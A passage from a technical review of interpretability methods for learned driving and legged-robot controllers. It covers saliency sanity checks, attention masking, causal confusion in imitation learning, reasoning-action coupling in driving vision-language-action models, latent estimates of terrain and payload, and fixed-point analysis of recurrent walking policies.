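$$\varphi(X) = \gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P}\frac{a_e\,w_e}{a_e + b_e}, \qquad \varphi_{\text{VBP}}(X) = c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P} a_e$$

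Here $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's value, $w_e$ is the weight of a connection, $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the activation and bias of the neuron it leads to, and $c$ is a constant. The mask leaves out the weights. Bojarski and colleagues argue that this makes little difference when the filters are small, since few paths then lead out of each pixel. But both sums stop at the last convolutional layer, so replacing all the weights in the three fully connected layers with random numbers would make the steering useless without changing the mask.

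The shifting test is also incomplete. The paper doesn't report how much of the image the enlarged regions covered, and it doesn't compare them with regions of the same size chosen another way, such as by an edge detector. Without its strong edges, a road scene is mostly asphalt and sky, and shifting asphalt sideways changes very little for any network. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) accepts the test as confirmation that the highlighted regions are relevant, although it calls VisualBackProp a heuristic.

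### Maps that survive random weights

Edge detectors became the standard comparison for saliency maps after Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested popular saliency methods on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer down to the input, and checked whether the saliency map changed. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with a properly trained network's. If a method's maps stay the same, it can't explain anything the network has learned.

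Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The sign of each pixel's score became unrelated to the original almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, so a person could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

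VisualBackProp was not among the methods tested, but the argument above shows that it would fail the first steps of the weight test by construction. The problem is worse for driving than for birds, because lane markings and kerbs are edges, which an edge detector would highlight without any network. Two observations suggest that VisualBackProp does more than detect edges. Its masks left out horizontal lines, and while a steering network was being trained on a public Udacity dataset, they changed gradually until they settled on the lane markings. The masks therefore depend on what the convolutional layers have learned, although they contain no information about how the later layers use it.

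*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of a randomization test depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. A fair test for a driving network would likewise need scenes with strong edges that are irrelevant to steering, such as tar seams or the shadows of power lines.

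### Masking what the network attends to

Attention seems to avoid the problem, because the attention weights are part of the computation. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a steering network that divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 locations. It computes a feature vector $x_i$ of 64 numbers for each location and multiplies it by an attention weight $\alpha_i$. The 200 weights sum to 1. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, sets the weights and predicts the turning radius. On highway and city recordings from Comma.ai, the mean steering error was about the same with attention (2.44 to 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting) as for a comparable network without it (2.54 degrees).

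A large weight still doesn't make a location influential. Suppose the next layer simply adds up the locations, each with its own readout vector $v_i$:

$$\hat{u} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i^\top x_i$$

A location with a high attention weight can contribute less to the output than one with a low weight. A location with $\alpha_i = 0.3$ and $v_i^\top x_i = 0.1$ contributes 0.03, while one with $\alpha_i = 0.05$ and $v_i^\top x_i = 4$ contributes 0.2. Kim and Canny expected such cases. They reason that attention has to include everything that might matter, such as bushes in the part of the picture where road signs usually stand, and that the later layers then determine whether it does.

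They therefore added a step they call causal filtering. It samples 500 points from the attention map, more densely where attention is high, and groups nearby points into blobs. It draws an outline around each blob, blacks out the pixels inside, and runs the network again. If the prediction gets no worse, the filter removes the blob from the map. It removed 62% of the blobs on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on a second set of highway recordings.

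More than half of what the attention map highlighted therefore made no measurable difference when masked on its own. But the filter tests one blob at a time, so if a network can steer by either the left or the right lane marking, it would do equally well without one of them, and the filter could discard both. Two consecutive frames in the VisualBackProp paper show something similar, where the left marking disappears and the visualization mask moves to the right one. Blacked-out patches are also unlike anything on a road, so part of the effect of masking may come from the patch itself.

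### Explanations in words

Passengers can't study heat maps while the car is moving. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, added a second network that writes sentences such as "the car slows down because the light is red". They distinguish introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from rationalizations, which only make its behaviour sound reasonable. To train this network, they collected BDD-X, a dataset of 77 hours of annotated dashcam video. Annotators were asked to imagine themselves as driving instructors, describe each action and give a reason for it. BDD-X is still a common benchmark for driving explanations, according to *X-Blocks* (2026).

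Kim and colleagues linked the explanation generator to the controller in two ways. Under strong alignment, the generator receives image features already weighted by the controller's attention. Under weak alignment, it has its own attention map, and training penalizes differences from the controller's map. A third version, the rationalizer, has no such link. Three judges rated the explanations for 250 video clips. A majority of the judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations with weak alignment, 64.0% of the rationalizations and 62.4% of the explanations with strong alignment. With only 250 clips, these differences could easily be due to chance.

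The judges could tell whether a sentence fitted the video, but not whether the network had used the traffic light. The training data can't show this either, because the annotators were explaining what a human driver did. A rationalizer that has learned what people usually say about red lights will be rated well whatever the controller responds to. There is better evidence for alignment in an example where the controller attended to a slow car ahead. The aligned models produced explanations that mentioned that car, while the rationalizer's explanation was that the car was turning right.

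### Nineteen neurons

Another approach is to make the controller small enough to inspect. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) connected 32 image features to the steering command through 19 neurons and 253 synapses, in a design loosely inspired by the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Hasani said in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that the network focused on the kerb and the horizon.

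The claim covers only the 19 neurons. The 32 features come from a convolutional network that is no easier to interpret than PilotNet's. Knowing that a neuron responds to feature 12 is of limited use without knowing what in the image produces feature 12.

A controller's small size makes it practical to relate single neurons to the car's position. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) did this for a controller of the same type, using the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading error. One neuron made finer distinctions when the car was to the right of the centre. The study also removed neurons and recorded how the car drove without them, which tests their function more directly than a correlation does.

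Lechner and colleagues also drove their car with disturbances added to its input. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, had predicted human steering best on recordings but failed to drive properly under these conditions. Codevilla and colleagues found the same mismatch between performance on recordings and driving performance in simulated cars, and one possible reason for it limits what any saliency map can establish.

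### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with an example of a driving network that learns the wrong cause. The camera's view includes both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A ten-minute drive recorded at ten frames per second might include ten braking episodes of three seconds each. If the light lags by one frame, the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong once at the start and once at the end of each episode, or 20 times in 6,000 frames (0.3%). But when the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so a network that follows this rule never brakes.

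Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. The cue is often a trace of the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls networks that depend on such traces copycats.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by printing the previous action on the screen of the video game Pong. The imitator given this information predicted held-out expert actions better than the one without it, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a different Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the game GTA V. The network that received the car's past path had lower prediction error on recordings, but it drove 54% as far as the one without it and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). Ordinary overfitting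 is unlikely to explain this, because the recordings were not in the training data.

A saliency map would probably have exposed the network's reliance on the brake light, because anyone can see that a dashboard lamp is the wrong thing to respond to. Causal filtering would correctly keep the lamp in the map, because it does cause the network's output, even though it didn't cause the human's braking. A cue spread over several frames is much harder to notice. The network can work out what the car was just doing from how the scenery moved between frames, and a map would then highlight the same lane markings and cars that a good driver uses. Kim and colleagues' 2018 controller receives four frames as well as the car's recent motion. Its error in predicting acceleration was 2.29 m/s², against 6.87 m/s² for an attention network that saw a single frame. Nobody can tell how much of that improvement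 comes from copying the car's recent motion unless the controller is allowed to drive.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to experiment while the policy acts. They describe the observation as $n$ separate factors and train one network that works with any subset of them:

$$\pi_G(x) = f\big([\,x \odot G,\ G\,]\big), \qquad G \in \{0,1\}^n$$

A zero in $G$ hides the corresponding factor. The method then picks a mask, runs the policy for an episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear regression that predicts reward from the mask. If the car drives better when the mask hides the brake light, the light gets a negative coefficient, and later episodes hide it more often. In a variant closer to DAgger, the masked policies still drive to collect states, but an expert then gives the right action for the states where the policies disagree most, and agreement with the expert replaces reward.

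This depends on having factors to mask, and a camera image does not provide "the brake light" as a separate input, so another network must first separate the scene into factors. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* points out that the demonstrations of masking used simplified environments with the misleading cue added by hand. It offers a method that needs no driving during training but deals only with the previous action. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires control over the state in which each demonstration starts, but no reward or expert to query. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a factor the expert used, but they tested it on a balancing pole and a simple two-dimensional arm, which are both much simpler than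 driving in traffic.

### Directions for speed and turning

More recent work on driving examines activations instead of pixels. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied transformers that forecast where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go next. These networks are not policies, but planners rely on their forecasts. Taş and Wagner sorted recorded movements into classes such as high or low speed and left or right turn, then trained linear probes to recognize the classes from the networks' activations. On data from the robotaxi company Waymo, the speed probe was right 94.5% of the time, although the network's inputs include past speeds.

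For each pair of opposites, the control vector is the main direction of the differences between the corresponding activations. Adding a multiple $\tau$ of the speed vector changed the forecast speed almost in proportion to $\tau$. With the vector refined by a sparse autoencoder, $\tau = -50$ lowered the speed by roughly 50%, and a straight line explained 98.4% of the variation, up from 96.9% without the refinement. In one example, a faster car also took a different route that still followed the lanes, so the vector does more than stretch the path.

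Despite their different names, the vectors for speed, acceleration and pedestrian to vehicle are probably all versions of a single direction for faster movement. The direction from low to high speed is only 11.5 degrees from the one for acceleration and 10.9 degrees from the one from pedestrian to vehicle. In a space of 128 dimensions, two unrelated directions would be close to 90 degrees apart. Only left and right had a clearly different direction.

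Taş and Wagner also used the speed vector to correct forecasts for slower traffic. After they slowed all future movement in the Waymo test data by about half, the vector cut the average error of the best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17 metres without retraining. But the correction matched the change they had made, and someone using it would have to know in advance that traffic had slowed. They measured everything on recordings, in which other cars never react to the forecast.

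### Whether the car follows its written reasoning

Many driving VLAs now write a sentence or more of reasoning before they output a path, which revives the question about introspection and rationalization. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested it by editing the text. They let a model write its reasoning, changed it, fed it back and recorded how far the path moved. Because any change in wording can have some effect, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

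$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,\, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}},\, a_{\text{self}})$$

$D$ is the average distance between two paths. The path with the model's own text is $a_{\text{self}}$, the path with the edited text is $a_T$, and the path with the paraphrase is $a_{\text{para}}$. For scale, the researchers also measured the shift from blanking the cameras. For the rewritten decisions in the table, another language model changed the stated manoeuvre, such as from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The last column gives the share of scenes with unedited text in which the path ended on the side the text had named.

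| Model and test data | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Stated side matches path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

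AutoVLA's text predicts its path very well, yet rewriting the decision in the text barely changes the path. The most likely explanation is that the images and driving instruction given to the model influence both the text and the path. ORION's small response is unsurprising because its planner receives an internal planning vector instead of the words.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its reasoning has no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the text isn't necessary, but a contrary decision in the text does shift the path. Manalu and colleagues call this coupling weak because the shift is only a fifth as large as the one from blanking the cameras. That comparison may understate the coupling, since passing a parked truck on the other side might call for a shift of only a metre or two, whereas a car without cameras could go anywhere.

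The agreement of 71 out of 155 is no better than chance. This may be partly because the measure uses only the end of the path, so it misses a swerve round a truck if the car then returns to its lane. Even so, if the stated side had much to do with the path, the paths for "left" and "right" should end further apart than the median of 1 centimetre that the study found.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and reran the model from scratch. This is more natural than adding a black patch because the edited image still looks like a street. The new reasoning no longer cited the missing object, so the text does respond to the scene. However, the path didn't always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its text from nudging right to nudging left but drove almost the same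 path. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a stronger result for two driving VLAs. The models produced nearly identical paths whether inserted reasoning called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration, as long as they had either camera images or the car's recent motion as input. The paper concludes that the reasoning is decorative in current driving VLAs, but Alpamayo-1.5's response to rewritten decisions suggests this depends on the model.

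Training may explain part of the difference. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes Alpamayo-R1 as trained with a reward for agreement between reasoning and action, but Manalu and colleagues state that the version they tested had only supervised training. Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same architecture plus reinforcement learning, responded more strongly to all three kinds of changed decision, but its stated direction did not match its path more often. These experiments used recorded scenes, so they measured only the direct effects of the edits.

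Some developers now check whether a car's stated reasoning agrees with its planned path while it is driving. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) has to translate between the two, because the reasoning refers to the scene ("yield to the cyclist") and the path is a list of coordinates. A monitor of this kind could stop a car that announces a left turn but plans a right one. It would pass AutoVLA in most scenes because the reasoning and the path agree, even though changing the reasoning would barely change the path.

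## What walking robots infer about terrain, friction and their own bodies

A camera captures most of what a driving network needs to steer, but it can't measure the grip of a wet floor or the weight of a bag on a robot's back. A walking robot can still adapt to both, because they affect how it moves after a command.

On many legged robots, the policy outputs a target angle $\hat q$ for each joint, and a simple controller turns it into a torque:

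$$\tau = K_p(\hat q - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the measured angle, $\dot q$ is the joint's speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. With $K_p = 55$ newton metres per radian, a joint that holds still against a load of 5.5 newton metres must stay 0.1 radians, or almost 6 degrees, short of its target. A heavier load widens the gap, so a policy that receives its recent commands and the joint readings has evidence about the load. It also has evidence about terrain and friction, because a foot that hits a step stops early and a foot on ice keeps moving after it should have stopped.

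### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built a training method called Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*) on this idea. They used it on the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot, with two phases of training, both in simulation.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies a vector $e_t$ of 17 privileged values: three for the payload's mass and position, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the terrain. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into a latent $z_t$ of eight numbers. The policy receives this latent together with 30 sensor values $x_t$ and its previous command, and outputs 12 target angles:

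$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t,\ a_{t-1},\ z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together for 1.2 billion simulated steps, which takes about a day on a desktop computer. Because the reward drives this training, it determines what the latent contains. The encoder doesn't have to keep friction and payload in separate components, or keep a quantity at all if the right movement doesn't depend on it.

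A real robot has no access to $e_t$. In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module $\phi$, learns to estimate the latent from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\ a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2$$

During this phase, Kumar and colleagues let the simulated robot walk with the module's own estimates and use the true latent as the training target, much as DAgger uses an expert's actions. Because the estimates are useless at first, the module also trains on examples of bad walking, which it would not see if the robot walked with the true latent. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026), on quadrupeds that carry payloads, trains its module in two steps, first while the robot walks with the true latent and then while it walks with the module's estimates.

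On the A1, the policy runs 100 times a second and the module 10 times. Kumar and colleagues compared several controllers in simulation, with slightly wider ranges of friction, payload and motor strength than in training and with new values about once every 100 steps:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy with the true latent | 76.2% |
| Policy with the estimated latent (RMA) | 73.5% |
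| Policy trained without a latent | 62.4% |
| Module that estimates the 17 values themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module removed | 52.1% |

Performance drops by less than three points when the policy uses an estimate of the latent instead of its true value. Removing the estimation module lowers performance by 21 points, but this overstates the estimate's benefit because the policy had learned to rely on it. The 11-point advantage over a policy trained without a latent is a fairer measure.

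On the real robot, the full system carried up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate. Without the module, the robot rarely fell, but it stopped making progress with payloads above 8 kg. Kumar and colleagues also plotted some of the latent's eight components during single runs. Two components changed when the robot's feet began to slip on oiled plastic and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. A different pair jumped when someone threw a 5 kg payload onto the robot's back. The latent clearly responds to these events, but plots of two components from single runs are too little evidence to label one component "friction" and another "payload".

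### What half a second of walking can reveal

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it lead to different readings. Whether they do depends on how the robot moves, and friction is the clearest example. A foot stays in place as long as the sideways force $F_t$ is small enough compared with the vertical force $F_n$:

$$|F_t| \le \mu_f F_n$$

Suppose a robot walks gently enough that the sideways force on its feet never exceeds 0.2 times the vertical force. Its sensor readings are then the same whether the friction coefficient $\mu_f$ is 0.3 or 1. They show only that the coefficient is at least 0.2, so even a good estimator can do no better than choose a value that was typical in training. Once a foot slips, the coefficient affects both the forces on the foot and the leg's movement.

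Two parameters can also have the same effect. If a motor delivers a fraction $m$ of its normal torque, the gap between target and measured angle in a joint that holds a load $L$ is

$$\hat q - q = \frac{L}{m\,K_p}$$

A load of 5.5 newton metres on a motor at 90% strength leaves a gap of 0.111 radians, and so does a load of 6.1 newton metres on a motor at full strength. The two cases are indistinguishable while the robot stands still. Lifting the leg distinguishes them because it takes the payload off the leg but does not change the motor's strength.

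For small changes, both cases fit one equation, in which $J$ describes how strongly the readings $y$ respond to the hidden parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta y \approx J\,\Delta\theta$$

Friction does not affect the readings until a foot slips, so its column in $J$ is zero until then. Load and motor strength in a standing leg have proportional columns, so the readings determine only a combination of the two. $J$ changes with the robot's movements, which is why *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) has the robot perform motions that make the readings sensitive to the parameters being estimated.

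A weak motor and a heavy load both require a higher target angle, so a policy can make the right correction without distinguishing between them. This ambiguity matters less for walking than for interpreting the policy. Kumar and colleagues argue that the latent doesn't have to be correct as long as it leads to the right action, and they take the poor result for estimating all 17 values as a sign that doing so is difficult and unnecessary. A probe for payload could therefore score badly on the latent of a robot that carries payloads well. Conversely, if motor strength never varied in the simulator, the probe could score nearly perfectly there and then indicate a payload on a real robot that only has weak motors.

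More recent controllers have returned to explicit estimates for tasks that need them. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) gives its policy both a latent and estimates of the loaded robot's inertial properties, so that the robot can place its feet precisely while carrying unknown payloads. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) estimates only the net force on the robot along three axes, so it doesn't have to estimate the payload's full state.

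### Decoding the ground

A latent of this kind can be translated back into physical quantities. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that walked through mud, snow and running water without a camera. They first trained a teacher policy in simulation with 71 privileged values, including contact forces, friction under each foot and the height of the ground at nine points around it. The teacher compresses these into a latent $\bar l_t$ of 64 numbers. A student policy then learns from two seconds of body readings to reproduce both the teacher's action $\bar a_t$ and its latent:

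$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar a_t - a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar l_t - l_t \rVert^2$$

When Lee and colleagues left out the second term, the student did about as well on slopes and under sideways pushes but climbed fewer steps.

After training, they froze the student and fitted a decoder that predicts each privileged value $y_i$, giving an estimate $m_i$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = \sum_i \left[\frac{(m_i - y_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i\right]$$

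When a front foot hit a step, the decoded height of the ground ahead rose, and so did its uncertainty. On a wet whiteboard, the decoded friction fell as soon as the first foot slipped, stayed low during the crossing, and rose about two seconds after the robot was back on normal ground. The student's memory is also two seconds long, so the estimate may have recovered because the slip had dropped out of that memory, rather than because of new evidence of better grip.

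When the robot carried a 10 kg payload, the decoder output a downward force on the body. The simulator had applied forces to the robot but had never added a payload, so a force was the closest match the decoder could output. In dense vegetation, it output a force against the direction of travel, which reasonably describes the resistance from the plants.

The decoder also receives the robot's current readings, so some of what it predicts may come from those readings instead of the latent. The student was trained to copy a latent made from the same privileged values that the decoder predicts, so it would be surprising if none of them could be recovered.

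Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, gave ANYmal depth sensors, which see a step before the foot reaches it but can mistake tall grass for solid ground. A recurrent network combines the two kinds of evidence into what they call a belief state $b_t$:

$$b'_t,\ h_{t+1} = \mathrm{RNN}(o^p_t,\ l^e_t,\ h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma(g_a(b'_t)), \qquad b_t = g_b(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot l^e_t$$

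The inputs are the body readings $o^p_t$, features $l^e_t$ from the measured terrain heights, and the memory $h_t$. The functions $g_a$ and $g_b$ are small networks, and $\alpha_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the terrain measurement enters the belief directly. The model is trained to use the belief both to reproduce the teacher's action and to reconstruct the true terrain and other privileged values, so the decoder is part of the training here.

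Miki and colleagues then placed misleading obstacles in front of the robot. The sensors registered a foam block as solid, and the decoded terrain showed it as solid too until the foot sank in. The decoded height then dropped and stayed low after the foot had left the foam. When the robot touched a clear acrylic block that the sensors had missed, the decoded height rose and the robot changed its gait. The decoded friction also fell when the robot stepped onto a slippery platform. These tests show that the belief follows evidence from the legs when that evidence conflicts with the sensors. They don't show whether the revised height causes the new gait, since the contact could cause both.

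### Estimates nobody asked for

OpenAI's robot hand, which turned a Rubik's cube with its fingers, was controlled by a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning in simulations with many cube sizes, masses and other physical settings. The network was not trained to copy a teacher's latent or to produce a reconstruction. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports probes, each with one hidden layer of 64 units, that predicted from the network's memory whether a quantity was above or below its average. At the start of a rollout, the probes did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Within seconds, accuracy passed 80% for cube size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass. A finer probe that predicted which of eight ranges the cube size fell in started with three bits of uncertainty, which dropped by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds.

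The memory of a second policy, which turned a plain block by tossing it, held more information about mass. OpenAI's explanation is that mass matters more to a policy that throws things. Tossing an object gives better evidence of its mass than turning it slowly, which could also explain the difference. Probing the slow policy's memory while it tossed a block would help separate the two explanations.

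*Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) looks for similar information in a transformer that controls Digit, a 1.6-metre humanoid robot. The transformer receives the last 16 pairs of observations and actions, which cover about a third of a second. When the robot walked from flat ground down a slope and onto flat ground again, it changed to small steps on the slope, though it had not been trained to. Some of the 192 units in the transformer's last layer were strongly active in normal walking and weakly active on the slope, and a two-dimensional plot of all the units' activity showed separate clusters for the two kinds of terrain. When a foot caught on a step, which had never happened in training, the average activity spiked, and the robot lifted its legs higher and faster on the next attempts.

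In this walk, the gait changed whenever the terrain did, so a unit that tracks step length would look like one that tracks slope. The joint angles fed into the network probably also differ between slope and flat ground. The same problem affects *MILD* (2026), in which a two-legged robot's latent values cluster by ground stiffness. To separate terrain from gait, one could command the same step length on both surfaces, or different step lengths on one surface.

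### Adapting to a different body

If a controller can infer a payload, it might also infer longer legs or a broken motor. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) extends RMA in this direction. Its base policy trains on many simulated quadrupeds and receives a true description of each body. An adaptation module then learns to estimate that description from the history of observations.

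*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trains one policy on randomly generated robots and gives it a much longer memory, which continues after a fall. The policy controls legged and wheeled robots that were not in its training data, including some with damaged limbs, and uses poor first attempts to do better in later ones. Because its weights are fixed, this improvement must come from something in the memory, which could be an estimate of leg length or just a record of which commands failed.

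A controller can work on many bodies without inferring anything about them. PolyMorph (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), for example, controls robots with two, three or four legs, but it receives a file that describes the robot's joints and links.

### From decodable to used

Lee and colleagues regard their decoded terrain as a strong indicator that the policy builds an internal representation of its surroundings and uses it to make decisions. The decoder supports the claim that the policy builds a representation, but their evidence about how it makes decisions shows only that it uses its *history*. Student policies with two seconds of memory climbed higher steps than those with 20 milliseconds, and they strayed 35.5% less from their course when pushed sideways. A saliency map over time showed that the commanded foot height was still sensitive to joint readings from a collision more than a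 second earlier. However, the network could have learned to raise a foot after a collision without estimating the height of any step.

Probing closer to the output gives only slightly stronger evidence that a policy uses terrain information. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a blind walker whose memory had to support a reconstruction of the terrain during training, but the reconstruction never reached the part that chooses actions. Linear probes could still recover terrain information from the last layer before the action. That layer was not directly trained to preserve this information, which makes it more likely that the policy needs it. However, a few layers with random weights would also pass on much of their input, so the probe results need to be compared with those for a random network.

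A better test is to overwrite the estimate while the robot walks. None of the walking studies above reports recording a latent on one kind of ground and giving it to the policy on another. Kumar and colleagues came closest when they removed the adaptation module on the real A1. The robot performed worse, so the policy depends on the latent as a whole, but the result can't be tied to any part of the latent that represents friction or payload. They also don't say what the policy received in place of the module's output.

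Researchers have also tested related systems by changing their internal states. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) divides the internal state of a model that predicts simulated movement into four groups of eight numbers. A planner uses the model to choose actions. The researchers replaced one group at a time with its average while HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, was moving. Replacing either of two groups reduced the total reward in all five training runs, and replacing either of the others reduced it in four of the five. All four groups seem to affect performance, but none has a known physical meaning. *VAE-Loco* (2022) produced a range of trotting movements by injecting oscillations into two dimensions of a latent that represents the gait rather than the ground.

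OpenAI's experiments on the hand are the most informative. In simulation, the researchers erased the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips of the cube. The next flip took longer, and later flips became faster again, much as at the start of a trial, when the average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds to around 4 seconds. When the researchers instead kept the memory but changed the physics, the policy failed more often than after its memory had been erased. Outdated information was apparently worse than none, as one would expect if the policy acts on what it has stored. However, the sudden change in physics may also have disturbed the grip, so this is weaker evidence than swapping memories with the physics held constant would provide.

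RMA would be a good system for such a swap, because everything its policy receives about the past, apart from the previous command, passes through a latent of eight numbers. A researcher could record the latent on oiled plastic and feed it to a robot on dry concrete, with a latent from another dry run as a control. If the robot took the steps it normally takes on oil, the latent would be sufficient to produce that gait. Testing whether friction is responsible would require recordings that differ only in friction, which are easier to make in simulation.

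The experimenter would have to keep reapplying the swap, since the module replaces the latent ten times a second. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the memory of policies that navigate mazes and play video games, and the memory soon returned to its usual cycle. On a walking robot, a wrong estimate of friction might not correct itself so easily. With the latent for oil, the robot may step so carefully that its feet never push hard enough to test the concrete, so its readings would fit a slippery floor as well as a dry one. Restoring the module's own estimates after a few seconds would show whether the robot returns to its normal gait or keeps walking as if on oil.

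## How recurrent walking controllers produce rhythm and balance

A simulated ANYmal walking at 2 m/s takes about 2.3 strides a second. If its controller is a recurrent network that updates 50 times a second, the network's memory, or hidden state, takes on about 22 values in each stride and nearly repeats them in the next. These values form a loop when plotted in two or three dimensions.

The loop alone doesn't show where the rhythm comes from. The network may generate it and impose it on the legs, or the legs may swing for mechanical reasons while the network follows their sensor signals. Or the rhythm may exist only while the network and body are connected. To tell these cases apart, researchers treat the controller as a dynamical system and study how its hidden state changes under different inputs.

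### Fixed points and limit cycles

A recurrent network updates its hidden state $h$ from the previous state and the current input $u$:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t,\ u_t)$$

If the input stays constant, there may be states that the update leaves unchanged, $h^* = F(h^*, u)$. These are fixed points. Running the network for long enough can lead to a stable one, but not to a saddle, which attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, search for both kinds by minimizing half the squared distance between a state and its successor. For a network that updates in steps, this is

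$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, u) - h \rVert^2$$

The search starts from many states the network visited during its task, because $q$ can have several minima. $q$ is zero at a fixed point. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), for example, accepts a candidate only when the squared distance is below $10^{-10}$.

Near a fixed point, a small displacement $\delta$ changes almost linearly:

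$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t, \qquad J = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right|_{h^*}$$

Each eigenvalue of $J$ multiplies the displacement along one direction at every update, as $1-k$ did for the robot on a line. The displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues also rotates the state. At 50 updates a second, a pair with magnitude 1.02 and an angle of 14.4 degrees makes the state circle the fixed point once every 25 updates, or twice a second, and increases its distance from that point by 64% per turn. In a trained network, this growth eventually stops because the units saturate, and the state may settle on a closed orbit, which is called a limit cycle if nearby trajectories converge on it.

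Engineers build simple limit cycles into some walking controllers. In *Online Optimization of Central Pattern Generators for Quadruped Locomotion* (2024), each leg has an oscillator with an amplitude $r$ and a phase $\theta$. Without connections to the other legs, it follows

$$\dot r = \alpha(\mu^2 - r^2)\,r, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega$$

The centre, $r = 0$, is an unstable fixed point, and the circle $r = \mu$ is the limit cycle. After a disturbance, the amplitude returns to $\mu$, but a change in phase is permanent because nothing pulls $\theta$ back.

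Sussillo and Barak found a similar arrangement in a 200-unit network they had trained to produce sine waves. A constant input selected one of 51 frequencies. For every frequency, a fixed point with exactly two unstable directions lay in the middle of the orbit, and the rotation speed in those two directions closely matched the target frequency. Each fixed point existed only for its own input, so a search with the input set to zero would have missed it. This dependence on the input complicates the analysis of walking robots, whose sensor readings never stay constant.

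### Tangling and speed

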